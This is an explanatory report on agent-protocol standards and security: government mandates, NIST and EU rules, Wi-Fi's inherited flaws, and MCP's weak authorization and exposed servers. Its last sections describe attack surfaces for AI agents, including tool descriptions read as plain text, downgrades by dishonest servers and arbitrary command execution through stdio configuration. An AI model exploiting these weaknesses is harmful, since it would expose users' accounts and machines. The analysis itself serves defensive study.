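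Agencies could also avoid using OSI without breaking the rule. An agency head could waive it where compliance would harm the agency's work or cost too much. Agencies could also buy other protocols alongside the required ones "for the indefinite future", so an office could order equipment that supported OSI, as the rule required, and run TCP/IP on it.

By then TCP/IP had the users and the working products. In May 1995, NIST's *Approval of Federal Information Processing Standards Publications (FIPS) 146-2* removed the requirement. The revision dropped stimulating OSI products from its list of aims and named the IETF among the bodies whose standards agencies could use.

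### Before or after the design has proved itself

When the EU required USB-C, it had been on sale for about seven years and many of the devices covered already used it, so legislators only had to bring in the holdouts. With GOSIP, officials had to create a market for products that were mostly not yet available. The ARPANET's switch to TCP/IP is closer to the USB-C case because TCP/IP already worked.

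The two rules also differed in scope and strictness. The USB-C rule applies to everyone who sells a phone in the EU, while GOSIP applied to only one buyer, which allowed exceptions. A stricter GOSIP might have lasted longer, but it would have forced agencies to rely on late and expensive products, which would hardly have been better. This suggests that a government should wait for a working design before it requires one.

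By this test, MCP's method for calling tools is a plausible candidate for an eventual mandate, but Google's and OpenAI's shopping protocols are not, because neither has proved able to serve the whole market.

### What NIST has done about agents

The US government now prefers to let industry lead. The National Technology Transfer and Advancement Act of 1995 directs agencies to use standards from voluntary consensus bodies, as NIST's *Withdrawn FIPS Listed by Number* (2016) explains. Under government guidance, such bodies should offer balance, due process and appeals. MCP's governance might not qualify, because its lead maintainers have a veto.

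On February 17, 2026, NIST's *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation* set out a program in three parts:

- **Industry standards.** NIST holds technical meetings, looks for gaps and writes voluntary guidelines, and it works to keep the United States influential in international standards bodies.
- **Open protocols.** NIST looks for barriers to interoperable protocols, while the National Science Foundation funds the development and security of open-source projects.
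- **Research.** NIST studies how agents can prove their identity and develops security tests that protocol designers and buyers can use.

None of this compels a company to do anything. NIST's *AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026) describes the guidelines as voluntary.

Most of the output so far concerns identity. NIST's concept paper *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026) asked what information an agent's identity should contain, whether that identity should last beyond one task, and how to issue and revoke an agent's keys. It drew more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026). *Shaping the future of AI security*, a summary by the law firm Hogan Lovells, lists MCP among the standards under consideration but notes that agents from unknown outside parties are out of scope for now. DAWN,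 the IETF group on finding agents, left out the same problem.

In August, NIST drew on the responses in *Back to the Future*, which warned companies against repeating old mistakes, such as letting an agent log in with its user's password or giving it a key that never expires. It recommended existing standards, including OAuth 2.0, which lets a user grant limited access without sharing a password. It also warned that people start clicking "allow" without reading when agents ask for approval too often. In September, NIST (2026) completed guidelines on protecting access tokens, and in October, Booth's (2026) *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* continued the series on identity.

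This is useful advice, but after ten months the initiative has not produced a protocol or a test that products must pass. In August, intelligence official Doug Cossa said that even the government's agencies lack a unified system for identifying agents, according to PYMNTS's *US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital IDs for AI Agents* (2026).

The NIST center that leads the initiative has also had a difficult year. In February it was called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). It was later renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), after a presidential order to use "super intelligence" in place of "AI". In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that three of the center's senior officials would move to the White House. In November, ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI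 safety* (2026) reported that the center had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. The center did release a draft for comment two weeks later, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), but the draft is about evaluation, not agent protocols.

### What the Cyber Resilience Act requires

The EU has chosen binding rules, though none mentions MCP or A2A. The Cyber Resilience Act covers hardware and software that can connect to a device or network, so a company that sells an installable MCP server or a desktop assistant with an MCP client in the EU has to follow it.

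The first duties began on September 11, 2026. The Brussels Times' *EU mandates rapid disclosure of cyber vulnerabilities in digital products* (2026) gives the deadlines. If the maker of the assistant learns that attackers are using a flaw in its MCP client, it must send the authorities an early warning within 24 hours, a full notification within 72 hours, and a final report no later than 14 days after a fix or workaround is available. If the flaw is in an open-source library, the maker must also tell the library's maintainers, which should help other products that use the library.

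The main duties start on December 11, 2027. Makers will have to sell products with secure default settings and no known exploitable vulnerabilities, protect them against unauthorized access, and supply security updates, normally for at least five years. An assistant sold that month would need updates until December 2032. MCP may remove a feature 12 months after deprecating it, so the assistant could outlast parts of the protocol it was built on, and its maker would have to adapt it. Fines for breaking the main requirements can reach €15 million or 2.5 percent of worldwide revenue, whichever is higher.

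The act has two large gaps for agents. It covers an online service only if the service is part of a product, such as a server that an assistant's maker runs and the app needs for one of its functions. It generally does not cover an airline's MCP server that any assistant can call, although other EU security laws may apply to the airline. The act also exempts volunteers who publish free software non-commercially. Foundations that support open-source software for commercial use have lighter duties and face no fines, and the Linux Foundation is probably one of these for the official MCP libraries.

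### What the AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act regulates AI systems mainly by what people use them for. Few rules apply to an agent that books restaurants, though since August 2026 it has had to be clear to people that they are dealing with an AI. An agent that screens job applicants counts as high-risk, so its maker must ensure that it logs events automatically, that a person can oversee and stop it, and that it resists attacks.

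Those high-risk duties were due to take effect on August 2, 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed a delay, and in May 2026 negotiators for Parliament and the Council agreed to move the date to December 2, 2027, for uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and to August 2, 2028, for AI built into products, such as medical devices, that already have their own safety laws.

The act also affects some toolmakers. If the hiring agent relies on a commercial service that checks applicants' qualifications through MCP, the agent's maker and the service must agree in writing on the information and technical help the service will provide so that the maker can comply. Free, open-source tools are exempt. The act doesn't require the protocol to carry a log or a stop command. A maker can meet its duties entirely within its own application, and two makers may meet them in incompatible ways.

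### How a standard acquires legal force

Neither the Cyber Resilience Act nor the AI Act explains in technical detail what, say, adequate protection against unauthorized access is. The EU leaves this to harmonized standards:

1. The law states the goal in general terms.
2. The Commission asks one or more of the three official European standards bodies (CEN, CENELEC and ETSI) to write a standard for it.
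3. Their committees draft the text and approve it under their own rules.
4. The Commission checks the standard and publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal.
5. Authorities then presume that a product that follows the standard meets the legal requirements it covers.

The standard is legally voluntary but close to compulsory in practice. A maker that ignores it has to show in some other way that its product meets the law, which can be expensive. For example, the Cyber Resilience Act classes voice assistants for the home as "important" products. A maker that fully applies the relevant harmonized standards can assess such an assistant itself, but one that doesn't must pay an outside assessor.

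The charger directive is stricter because it writes the USB-C standard directly into the law, so a phone maker can't comply by proving that another connector is just as good. USB-C also shows how a privately written specification can become a legal requirement. The USB-IF's members wrote it, the International Electrotechnical Commission adopted it as an international standard, and CENELEC adopted that as a European one. MCP or A2A could take a similar route, but neither has.

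Harmonized standards are weakest at the second and third steps. In 2023 the Commission requested standards to support the AI Act, due by April 2025. The committees missed the deadline, which was a main reason for postponing the high-risk duties. Access has also been a problem, because standards bodies often charge for their documents. Four standards, mostly on toy safety, became free to read only after a ruling by the EU's highest court in March 2024. Developers used to downloading MCP's specification for free would probably not welcome a paid version.

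### Would a mandate freeze agent protocols?

Critics of public rules would point to MCP's July 2026 revision. Suppose a government had copied the charger directive in early 2026 and required the version of MCP current at the time. Servers would have had to keep the opening handshake that the maintainers removed a few months later. Even a quick legal update takes months to allow for consultation and possible objections, while MCP now plans two releases a year.

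Supporters can reply that a law doesn't have to name an edition, or even a protocol. It could require the largest AI applications to accept outside tools through a published interface on equal terms, or require that users be able to withdraw an agent's access at any time. Harmonized standards could then supply the details and change without a new law. A general requirement like this would stay current longer than a precise one, but it would be harder to enforce because it gives a reluctant company more room to comply in form only, as the adapter clause showed.

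Protocols can become hard to change even without a law, as IPv4 did, because usually nobody can make all users switch at once. A public authority sometimes can, by setting a date after which the old version is no longer accepted. This worked on the ARPANET, which was small and funded by a single government department. No government has that much control over MCP's users worldwide, but the EU's charger deadline was enough to change the iPhone's charging port everywhere.

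## Whether security can be added after a standard has spread

The four views differ first on timing. Supporters of adoption accept a weak first version because they think an unused protocol protects nobody and engineers can strengthen it once people depend on it. Supporters of the other views want someone outside the company to check the design first, because they doubt that anyone can remove a weakness from millions of products afterwards.

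The dispute is mostly about inherited flaws, which are weaknesses in a specification or its defaults that pass to every product that follows it. A manufacturer can fix its own programming mistake with an update, but fixing an inherited flaw requires updating every manufacturer's products, and the corrected ones may no longer work with the rest. Wi-Fi has had several inherited flaws, and researchers have documented them unusually well.

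### WEP's 24-bit starting value

The first Wi-Fi standard, which the IEEE published in 1997, included an encryption method called Wired Equivalent Privacy (WEP). All the devices on a network normally shared one secret key. For each packet, the sender combined the key with a starting value and fed the result into a cipher called RC4, which produced a keystream, a long string of random-looking bits. The sender mixed the keystream into the message to encrypt it and sent the starting value with it, unencrypted. The receiver used the starting value and the shared key to produce the same keystream and recover the message.

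The key hardly ever changed, so the starting value had to be different for every packet. Otherwise two packets would get the same keystream. But the standard gave the starting value only 24 bits, which allows 2²⁴ = 16,777,216 values. Borisov, Goldberg and Wagner, in *Security of the WEP algorithm*, worked out how long these would last if a busy access point sent 1,500-byte packets at 11 megabits per second, then the top speed:

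16,777,216 × (1,500 × 8) / 11,000,000 ≈ 18,300 seconds, or about five hours

After that, values have to repeat. *Intercepting Mobile Communications* (2001), a conference paper by the same researchers, assumed a more realistic 5 megabits per second and still put the time at less than half a day.

A device that picks its starting values at random will repeat one much sooner, for the same reason that two people in a class of 23 probably share a birthday. The chance of at least one repeat among n packets is about 1 − e^(−n²/2N), where N is the number of possible values. This chance passes 50 percent after roughly 4,800 packets, or about five seconds at 11 megabits per second.

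Counting up from zero would avoid this if there were only one device. But the cards that Borisov and colleagues examined reset to zero whenever someone inserted them into a laptop, so laptops that shared a key kept reusing the same low numbers. The standard didn't require a device to change the value between packets.

### Why a repeat matters

WEP combined message and keystream with an operation called XOR, written ⊕, which gives 0 when two bits are the same and 1 when they differ. Applying the same keystream twice cancels it out. If P₁ and P₂ are two messages and K is the keystream that both of them used, an eavesdropper can combine the two encrypted packets:

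(P₁ ⊕ K) ⊕ (P₂ ⊕ K) = P₁ ⊕ P₂

For example, the messages 0110 and 0011 with the keystream 1011 become 1101 and 1000. Combining these gives 0101, the same result as combining the two original messages. The keystream cancels out, so the eavesdropper doesn't need the key. Anyone who knows one of the messages, perhaps because it is a standard login prompt, can then read the other.

The standard specified 40-bit keys because of US export rules on encryption. Manufacturers later sold versions with 104-bit keys, but the longer key doesn't help because the starting value stayed at 24 bits. Borisov and colleagues pointed out that no product could change that length and still comply with the standard.

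WEP's protection against tampering had a similar weakness. Each packet carried a checksum that was good at detecting errors caused by radio noise, but someone who altered a packet on purpose could work out how to change the checksum to match. In both cases the designers used a sound component in an unsafe way. They knew that reusing a keystream was dangerous, which is why they included a starting value in WEP.

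Borisov and colleagues thought that a public review by cryptographers would surely have prevented these problems. That is plausible, because outsiders found them soon after they started looking. A timeline in Shanghai Jiao Tong University's *WEP security* dates the first critique to March 2000. One of the critique's three authors was Bernard Aboba, who later co-wrote RFC 5218. But WEP came from the IEEE, an established standards body with a formal review process, so supporters of such bodies can't assume that the right specialists will take part.

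### The repair in two steps

The Wi-Fi industry replaced WEP in two steps. The first, Wi-Fi Protected Access (WPA), arrived in 2003 as an emergency measure for equipment people already owned. Microsoft's *The Cable Guy* (2003) said that WPA required new software in access points and computers but probably no new hardware. WPA kept the RC4 cipher so that old chips could run it. It made a fresh key for each packet and used a 48-bit counter, which would last about 9,700 years at the rate that used up WEP's values in five hours.

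The permanent repair, WPA2, followed in 2004 and used a stronger cipher, AES, which many experts expected to require new equipment, according to InternetNews' *WPA*. *NIST helps make WLANs more secure* (Grimes, 2006) reported that the Wi-Fi Alliance made WPA2 compulsory for newly certified products in March 2006, by which time more than 600 were available. NIST advised agencies with older equipment to add a separate layer of encryption. Its guide to the new methods, *Establishing Wireless Robust Security Networks* (Frankel, Eydt and colleagues, 2007), called WEP "inherently flawed".

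Owners were much slower than manufacturers to move away from WEP. *The Final Nail in WEP's Coffin* (Bittau, Handley and Lackey, May 2006) reported a survey of wireless networks in London and around Seattle. About half of all networks had no encryption. Of the encrypted networks, 76 percent in London and 85 percent around Seattle still used WEP, five years after newspapers had reported its flaws and three years after the software repair.

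Intruders broke into the retailer TJX in 2005 and stole data on at least 45 million payment cards. Canadian privacy officials later concluded that the intruders had probably got in through the Wi-Fi at two stores, and criticized the company for taking too long to replace WEP. The card industry's security council eventually banned the use of WEP after June 2010 in systems that handle card data.

By 2016 WEP had nearly disappeared. ISPreview (2016) reported that the security company Kaspersky had found it on 2.7 percent of 31 million hotspots worldwide, though another 22 percent had no encryption. In 2026, Kaspersky's *Wardriving assessment across Mexico* found WPA2 on about 80 percent of access points in three cities. IT-Online reported that only 2.9 percent of the networks used WPA3. These surveys cover different places and kinds of network, so they show only a rough trend. Most owners seem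 to have stopped using WEP when they replaced their routers, which would explain why its disappearance took more than a decade.

### KRACK

Researchers had mathematically proved the security of WPA2's handshake, the exchange of four messages in which a device and an access point agree on a fresh key. No one found a weakness in the handshake for 14 years, until Mathy Vanhoef of KU Leuven published key reinstallation attacks (KRACK) against it in October 2017.

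A device starts using the new key when it receives the third message. Radio messages sometimes get lost, so the access point sends the third message again if it gets no reply. A device that followed the standard and received the message twice would install the same key again and reset its packet counter. It would then encrypt new packets with the same keystream as earlier ones, a problem WEP also had.

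The proof was still correct. It showed that the key stays secret and that nobody can forge the handshake messages, and KRACK didn't contradict either point. As the project's website, KRACK Attacks, explains, the proof didn't cover when a device should install the key, so it didn't rule out installing it twice.

Vanhoef's *Key Reinstallation Attacks* lists results for 11 versions of Wi-Fi software. Seven were vulnerable to the attack on the main handshake, and all 11 to a related attack on the key for broadcast messages. The four that escaped the main attack included two versions of Windows and one of Apple's iOS. These three violated the standard by ignoring repeats of the handshake's third message, so a strict conformance test would have failed them for the behavior that protected them.

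The worst results were on Linux and Android. The standard suggested that a device clear the key from memory after installing it. Some software did this and then, when the third message arrived again, installed the cleared memory as the key. From then on, it encrypted everything with a key of all zeros. About half of Android devices had this flaw at the time, according to KRACK Attacks.

KRACK was much easier to repair than WEP. An updated device sends the same messages as before but does not install a key twice, so it still works with devices that nobody has updated. The Wi-Fi Alliance added a test for the flaw to its certification program. Devices that no longer got updates stayed vulnerable, though an attacker had to be within radio range and websites that used HTTPS had a second layer of protection. A year later, *Release the Kraken* (Vanhoef and Piessens, 2018) showed that the fix was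 incomplete. It described another way to make devices reinstall the broadcast key and concluded that preventing this was "harder than expected".

### FragAttacks

In May 2021 Vanhoef announced a further set of flaws on the website FragAttacks (2021). He had tested more than 75 devices, and every one was vulnerable to at least one of them. Three of the flaws were in the standard itself:

| Design flaw | What the standard left out | Origin |
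|---|---|---|
| Mixed keys | When a device splits a packet into fragments, the receiver doesn't have to check that they all used the same key | Fragmentation, part of Wi-Fi since 1997 |
| Leftover fragments | A device doesn't have to delete unfinished fragments when it disconnects or joins another network | Fragmentation, part of Wi-Fi since 1997 |
| Aggregation | Nothing protects the marker showing that a packet contains several smaller ones, so an attacker can change it | The 802.11n version of the standard, written in 2007 |

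According to FragAttacks, WPA's interim encryption in principle avoided both fragmentation flaws because it checked the whole packet after the receiver had reassembled the fragments. Both flaws affect the stronger encryption in WPA2 and WPA3 because it checks only the separate fragments. Vanhoef suggests in *Fragment and Forge* that these flaws lasted so long partly because people didn't think of fragmentation as a security feature, so nobody analyzed it rigorously. Ordinary Wi-Fi software could also interfere with researchers' tests and make a vulnerable device look safe.

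However, several IEEE members pointed out the aggregation flaw in 2007, while they were writing 802.11n. One said it was hard to see how anyone could exploit it, but that it was "clearly a flaw that is capable of being fixed". Many companies were already selling products based on a draft of the standard, so the group made the protection optional to keep those products working. Two devices would use it only if both supported it. None of the devices Vanhoef tested in 2020 supported it.

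The three design flaws are hard to exploit, and FragAttacks reported no known use by criminals. Ordinary programming mistakes were the bigger danger. Two of the four home routers that Vanhoef checked accepted unencrypted data even on a protected network. Certification could have caught such mistakes, and Vanhoef recommended testing for them when certifying products.

### Four other repairs

Engineers have also tried to add security to several of the Internet's older protocols, with very different results. The HTTPS figure in the table below comes from Google, and the email figures come from EasyDMARC, which sells email protection. NIST tracks the routing records. The DNSSEC figures are approximate and draw on measurements by APNIC, the Internet address registry for Asia and the Pacific, and Verisign, which runs .com.

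| Repair | Weakness in the original protocol | First published | Use in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| HTTPS | Anyone along the route can read or change a web page | 1995 | 95 to 99 percent of page loads in Chrome |
| Email sender checks (SPF, DKIM and DMARC) | Anyone can send a message under someone else's address | 2006 to 2015 | 47.7 percent of 1.8 million leading email domains publish a DMARC policy; 7.7 percent ask receivers to reject forgeries |
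| RPKI | Any network can claim to be the destination for someone else's Internet addresses | 2012 | Signed records cover more than half of routes |
| DNSSEC | An attacker can forge the answer when a computer looks up a website's address | 1997 | About a third of users have their lookups checked; about one .com name in twenty is signed |

**HTTPS** is ordinary web traffic sent over an encrypted connection. For two decades, mainly banks and shops used it, because a site needed a certificate that cost money and took some skill to install and renew. In late 2015, a nonprofit called Let's Encrypt, backed by Mozilla, Cisco and others, began issuing free certificates through software that also renews them automatically.

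Browser makers then discouraged sites from operating without encryption. In January 2017 Chrome began to label unencrypted pages "not secure" if they asked for passwords or card numbers, and in July 2018 it extended the label to all unencrypted pages. Browsers also restricted some new features, including a faster version of HTTP, to encrypted sites. According to Google, only 30 to 45 percent of page loads in Chrome used HTTPS in 2015, and the share reached its present level around 2020.

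A website's owner could turn on HTTPS without waiting for anyone else, because every browser already supported it. Doing so protected all of the site's visitors the same day.

**Email** was designed in the early 1980s, when its users mostly trusted one another, and a sender could put any address in the "From" line. Three checks now work together. With SPF, the owner of a domain such as example.com lists the servers that may send its mail. With DKIM, those servers sign each message. DMARC compares the results with the "From" line that the reader sees, and lets the domain's owner tell receivers whether to deliver a message that fails, treat it as suspicious, or reject it.

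Many domain owners were afraid to ask receivers to reject mail that failed authentication, because forwarding services and mailing lists alter messages in ways that can make genuine mail fail. When Yahoo asked receivers to do so in April 2014, its users' messages to mailing lists began to bounce, including those to the IETF's own lists.

Adoption of email authentication sped up when the largest receivers required it. From February 2024, Google and Yahoo required anyone who sent more than about 5,000 messages a day to their users to pass SPF and DKIM and to publish a DMARC policy. Microsoft followed in May 2025. In 2023, before these requirements, EasyDMARC found that 27.2 percent of leading domains had a policy. But domain owners can meet the DMARC requirement without asking receivers to act on forged messages, and many do. The checks also can't stop a fraudster who registers a similar-looking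 domain and sets it up correctly. The work is still unfinished, and the IETF scheduled four working groups on the security and usability of mail for its November 2026 meeting.

**RPKI** deals with a weakness in how networks tell one another which addresses they can reach. In February 2008, Pakistan's main telecom company tried to block YouTube inside the country but accidentally announced to the world that it was the destination for YouTube's addresses. Much of the world lost access to YouTube for about two hours. With RPKI, the holder of a block of addresses publishes a signed record of which network may announce them, and other networks can discard announcements that contradict it.

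This doesn't require every network to take part, because a few very large carriers connect the rest of the Internet. AT&T began to discard false announcements in 2019 and most of the other large carriers followed, so a false claim now usually spreads much less far. But RPKI checks only the final destination, so a network can still falsely claim to be on the way there. Another repair, BGPsec, would have each network sign its step of the route, but it needs every network along the way to take part, and hardly any have deployed it. If a random half of all networks did, a route through four networks would be fully protected about 6 percent of the time (0.5⁴).

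DNSSEC adds signatures to the system that turns a name such as example.com into a numerical address. It protects a lookup only if the owner has signed the name and the user's provider checks signatures. About 5 percent of .com names are signed, and about a third of users have providers that check. If the two are independent, a random user looking up a random .com name would be protected less than 2 percent of the time.

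The owner of a website gains little from signing its domain name with DNSSEC. HTTPS already protects most visitors from a forged address, because the impostor's site can't show the right certificate. No major browser warns people about unsigned names, either. Signing also adds a risk of outages. When Slack, a workplace messaging company, tried to introduce DNSSEC in September 2021, an error made its service unreachable for some users for up to a day. An expired RPKI record usually doesn't cause an outage, because other networks then treat the route as unsigned and keep using it.

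DNSSEC has been adopted much more widely where someone pays for it. The registry for .nl, the Dutch national domain, has long given companies that register names a discount for signing them with DNSSEC, and more than half of .nl names are signed.

### What a USB device claims to be

When someone plugs a device into a USB port, the device reports what type it is, such as a storage drive or a keyboard, and the computer accepts the report without verifying it. The designers wanted devices from any maker to work at once, and when USB appeared in 1996 it probably didn't occur to many people that a device might be designed to misreport its type.

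In August 2014 Karsten Nohl and Jakob Lell, of the German firm Security Research Labs, demonstrated the danger, under the name BadUSB, by reprogramming the controller chip inside some ordinary memory sticks. A reprogrammed stick could also present itself as a keyboard and type commands. Antivirus programs didn't help, because they scan the files on a stick and not the chip's own software. The attack didn't depend on a fault in the computer, which was following the USB specifications.

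The companies behind USB published an authentication specification for USB-C in 2016, and the USB-IF launched a program to support it in January 2019. The authentication works much like Matter's certificates in that the computer checks who made the device. A company could use this to make its laptops accept only certified chargers and drives.

Few products use it. A computer that refused every device without a certificate would reject the billions of keyboards, drives and chargers that people already own. As long as computers accept those devices, manufacturers have little reason to pay for certificates. As with Matter, a certificate would prove only where the device came from, not which software it was running.

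Some computer makers have added a simpler protection that requires nothing from the device. Since 2022, Apple's newer laptops have prompted the user to approve an unfamiliar USB accessory before it can exchange data. The user can still approve a malicious device, but may become suspicious if one suddenly identifies itself as a second keyboard.

### When late repair works

Much of the difference between these cases depends on whether the first company to adopt a repair benefits from it. Suppose a repair costs a company $20 and would be worth $100 to it if everyone it dealt with had the repair too. If the repair works only when both ends have it, and a share p of the others do, the company's benefit is $100 × p, which exceeds the cost only when p is above 20 percent. Until then, every company has reason to wait, so the repair may never spread. If the repair protects its adopter regardless of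 what others do, the company gets the full $100 benefit immediately.

Some security repairs work only if both sides adopt them, such as Wi-Fi's optional protection for aggregated packets, BGPsec and USB-C authentication. One side can make other repairs largely on its own, including the KRACK updates, Apple's prompt about USB accessories, and HTTPS once all browsers supported it. Designers can often look for a repair that one side can apply alone, even if a two-sided repair would be more thorough.

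If adopters gain little from a security measure, a few large parties may be able to give them a stronger reason to adopt it. A bulk sender that ignores Google's email rules may lose access to Gmail's users, a far greater burden than setting up DMARC. The card industry put similar pressure on shops that used WEP. This works best where most traffic passes through a few companies that can easily check whether others comply. Adopters do only what these companies check, which is why many DMARC policies don't ask receivers to block forged mail. Similarly, the Wi-Fi Alliance's WPA3 requirement did more to add WPA3 to new devices than to get owners to turn it on.

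The last condition is that someone can refuse the old version. New routers with WPA2 did not protect a neighbor who kept using WEP, and even the owner of a new router might leave WEP on for one old laptop. Refusal is easiest when few people still need the old version. In October 2018 the makers of Chrome, Firefox, Safari and Edge jointly announced that in 2020 they would drop two old versions of TLS, the encryption behind HTTPS. Google said only about 0.5 percent of Chrome's secure connections still used them. Even so, Mozilla briefly turned them back on in March 2020 because some government websites with COVID-19 information didn't work without them.

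HTTPS met all three conditions, although browsers still open unencrypted pages. RPKI met the first two fairly well, email mainly the second, and DNSSEC none of them outside a few national domains. The conditions came from studying these few well-known cases, so the fit is bound to look good. They also have more to do with how fast a repair spreads than with how good it is. Wi-Fi eventually met the last condition for WEP, but for years before that, attackers could read the traffic of anyone who hadn't replaced their router.

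### Backward compatibility and downgrades

Most security fixes to a standard have to work alongside the old version for a while, because otherwise people wouldn't risk installing them. But as long as a product accepts both versions, an attacker may be able to make two parties that support the new one use the old one, which is called a downgrade attack. Adding a secure version doesn't protect people from this until the insecure version is gone or products can determine when it is safe to use.

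In 2014, when a secure connection failed, web browsers tried again with an earlier version of the security protocol in case the server was old, sometimes going back as far as SSL 3.0, from 1996. An attacker on the network could deliberately cause these failures to force a browser onto the older version. Researchers at Google showed that SSL 3.0 had a serious flaw, using an attack they named POODLE, and browser makers removed SSL 3.0 within months. Hardly any websites still needed it, but the fallback had left nearly everyone exposed to the flaw.

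Protocol designers have two main defenses short of removing the old version. One is to have both sides confirm which versions each offered, using the new encryption keys to protect the exchange. If an attacker has removed the best option from the list, the two records won't match, and the two sides can end the connection. The other, used in TLS 1.3, is to have servers mark their reply when they agree to an older version, so that a newer client can tell something is wrong.

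The other defense is for the browser to remember that a site supports encryption. A website can instruct a browser to use only HTTPS with it from then on, and the browser will refuse an unencrypted connection even if HTTPS appears to be unavailable. The first visit remains exposed unless the site is on a list built into the browser. This approach suits any parties that connect repeatedly, and it lets each site refuse the old version when it is ready, without waiting for an Internet-wide deadline.

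If the maintainers of MCP published a security fix as an extension, it would work only when both sides of a connection supported it, as with Wi-Fi's aggregation protection. The few companies with the largest AI applications could get it widely adopted much as browser makers did with HTTPS, by warning users about servers that lack it and later refusing to connect to them.

They would also have to stop clients from falling back to an insecure version. MCP clients that follow the July 2026 revision can use the earlier handshake when they connect to an old server. That is harmless as long as the earlier version is about as secure as the new one. If a future version fixes a serious flaw, a dishonest server could avoid the fix by claiming to support only the old version. HTTPS wouldn't prevent this, because it protects the connection from outsiders, not from the server itself. A client could guard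 against it by recording which servers had already used the newer version. For servers it had never connected to, it would need a date after which it refused the old version.

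## Weaknesses that agent protocols already carry

MCP is two years old, and the products that use it already share weaknesses from its early design. The first version was meant for an application and a tool on the same computer, so it had no rules for logging in. The application could start whatever program its settings named, and the model read each tool's description as ordinary text. These choices carried little risk while one person picked both the application and the tools, but they are much riskier now that companies run MCP servers on the public Internet and some websites let visitors connect their own tools. A2A has had less use to expose its flaws, but its first agent cards had no signature to show who wrote them.

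### Authorization that servers may leave out

In March 2025 MCP gained an authorization framework based on the OAuth standard. The published wording makes authorization "OPTIONAL" and says a web server that supports it "SHOULD" follow the framework, a term that allows exceptions (Model Context Protocol, 2025). The July 2026 revision keeps this wording (Model Context Protocol, *Authorization*, 2026). *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) nevertheless describes the framework as mandatory from March 2025.

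There is a reasonable case for leaving authorization optional. A server that gives weather forecasts or searches public documentation doesn't need to identify its users, and requiring a login would only deter developers. But a server that gives anyone access to a company's invoices also follows the specification, so a conformance test can't distinguish a deliberately public server from one whose owner forgot to require a login. The specification is partly to blame because it doesn't require owners to declare that a server is public, but an owner who puts private data behind a server with no login is more to blame.

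Most of the open servers that Zhou and colleagues examined by hand were tests or demonstrations, but one gave access to more than 5,000 customer records, including names, phone numbers and home or business addresses. The server's owner had meant it for internal use.

### How many servers are open

Several groups have scanned the Internet for MCP servers. The security company Knostic did so in 2025 and checked a sample by hand. Zhou and colleagues took 28,715 candidates from two search engines that index Internet-connected machines, then sent each one an opening MCP message to see whether it answered correctly. Two of the researchers reviewed 100 of the confirmed servers and found one mistake. In *Exposed by Design*, Padilla (2026) drew on eleven sources, including software registries and MCP directories, and ran four scans between July 15 and 24, 2026.

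| Study | Servers checked | What the researchers counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knostic | 119, sampled from 1,862 | Servers that show their list of tools without a login | 100 percent |
| Zhou and colleagues | 7,973 | Servers with no authentication | 40.55 percent |
| Padilla, third scan | 464 | Servers that let anyone call a tool without credentials | 22.8 percent |
| Padilla, detailed tests | 414 | Servers without OAuth | 91.8 percent |

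The studies in the first three rows measured different things and looked in different places, so their figures don't show rapid progress. For example, a server can show its list of tools to everyone and still require a login before it runs one. Padilla's method confirmed a server only if it answered the opening message without an authentication error, which left out servers that demand a login immediately. The true share of open servers in that scan was therefore probably below 22.8 percent.

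The 91.8 percent figure is the most likely to mislead because it includes servers that aren't open to everyone. These servers use an API key or a fixed token, a long password that a program sends with each request, although Padilla found that some fixed tokens were predictable or even empty.

### Logins with missing checks

A server that uses OAuth is still unsafe if its login skips important checks. Zhou and colleagues tested 119 servers that use OAuth and found at least one flaw in each, 325 in total.

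The most common flaw involved registration. An application normally has to be registered with a login service before it can request access to a user's account. Nobody can register every AI application with every server in advance, so the March 2025 revision recommended that servers let applications register themselves automatically. When an application registers, it supplies a return address, where the login service later sends proof that the user has approved the request. On 114 of the 119 servers, the service accepted any return address from anyone, so a user who approved a misleading request could give an attacker access to the account. On 81 servers, the service also let applications skip or weaken a check that stops anyone who intercepts the proof from using it.

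The sample leans toward weaker servers because Zhou and colleagues tested only servers that allow automatic registration and had to leave out 316 with strict company access controls. OAuth is also hard to implement properly outside MCP. An earlier survey they cite found that 97 of 100 login providers left at least one known threat unaddressed.

Most of these faults are therefore in the products, but MCP's designers made one of them much more likely. They recommended automatic registration because it let unfamiliar programs connect, and developers adopted it without the restrictions that would have made it safer. Seven of the nine CVEs (entries in the public catalog of vulnerabilities) that the researchers obtained came from this flaw.

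### What the authorization revisions repaired

The maintainers have tightened the rules in each revision since. In June 2025 they added the rule that ties each access token to a single server. In November 2025 they switched their preferred registration method to one in which an application's maker publishes a file on its own website listing the application's permitted return addresses, and the login service reads that file. An attacker can still publish a file, but not on the website of the application they want to imitate.

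The July 2026 revision deprecated automatic registration, according to Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes*. Login services that don't support the newer method can still use automatic registration, and the maintainers can't remove it before July 2027 under the 12-month rule.

The same revision addressed a weakness in applications that work with several login services. A dishonest service could trick the application into sending it proof of approval issued by an honest one. Applications must now check the name of the service that sent the proof, if the reply includes one. But login services only "should" include their name, so the application skips the check when the name is missing and the service never promised to provide it. A later revision of Model Context Protocol is expected to make the name compulsory. Until then, this is another fix that works only when both sides have adopted it.

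None of these changes affects a server that has no login. Researchers at the security company Akamai say the July revision removes the risk that someone takes over another user's session, but warn that each developer now has to protect any data a tool keeps between calls. A shop that gives the model a basket number, for example, has to check that the basket belongs to the person whose agent sends the number back.

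### A local transport that starts the program it is told to

An AI application usually connects to a tool on the same computer through a transport called stdio. The application reads a command from its configuration, starts the program the command names, and exchanges messages with it directly.

MCP's official software kits run whatever command they receive without checking it. If the command starts a program that isn't an MCP server, the application reports an error, but the program still runs. Anyone who can change the configuration can therefore run any program on the machine. In April 2026, OX Security's *Anthropic design choice Exposes 150M+ Downloads and up to 200K Servers* described this behavior as a critical flaw at the core of MCP.

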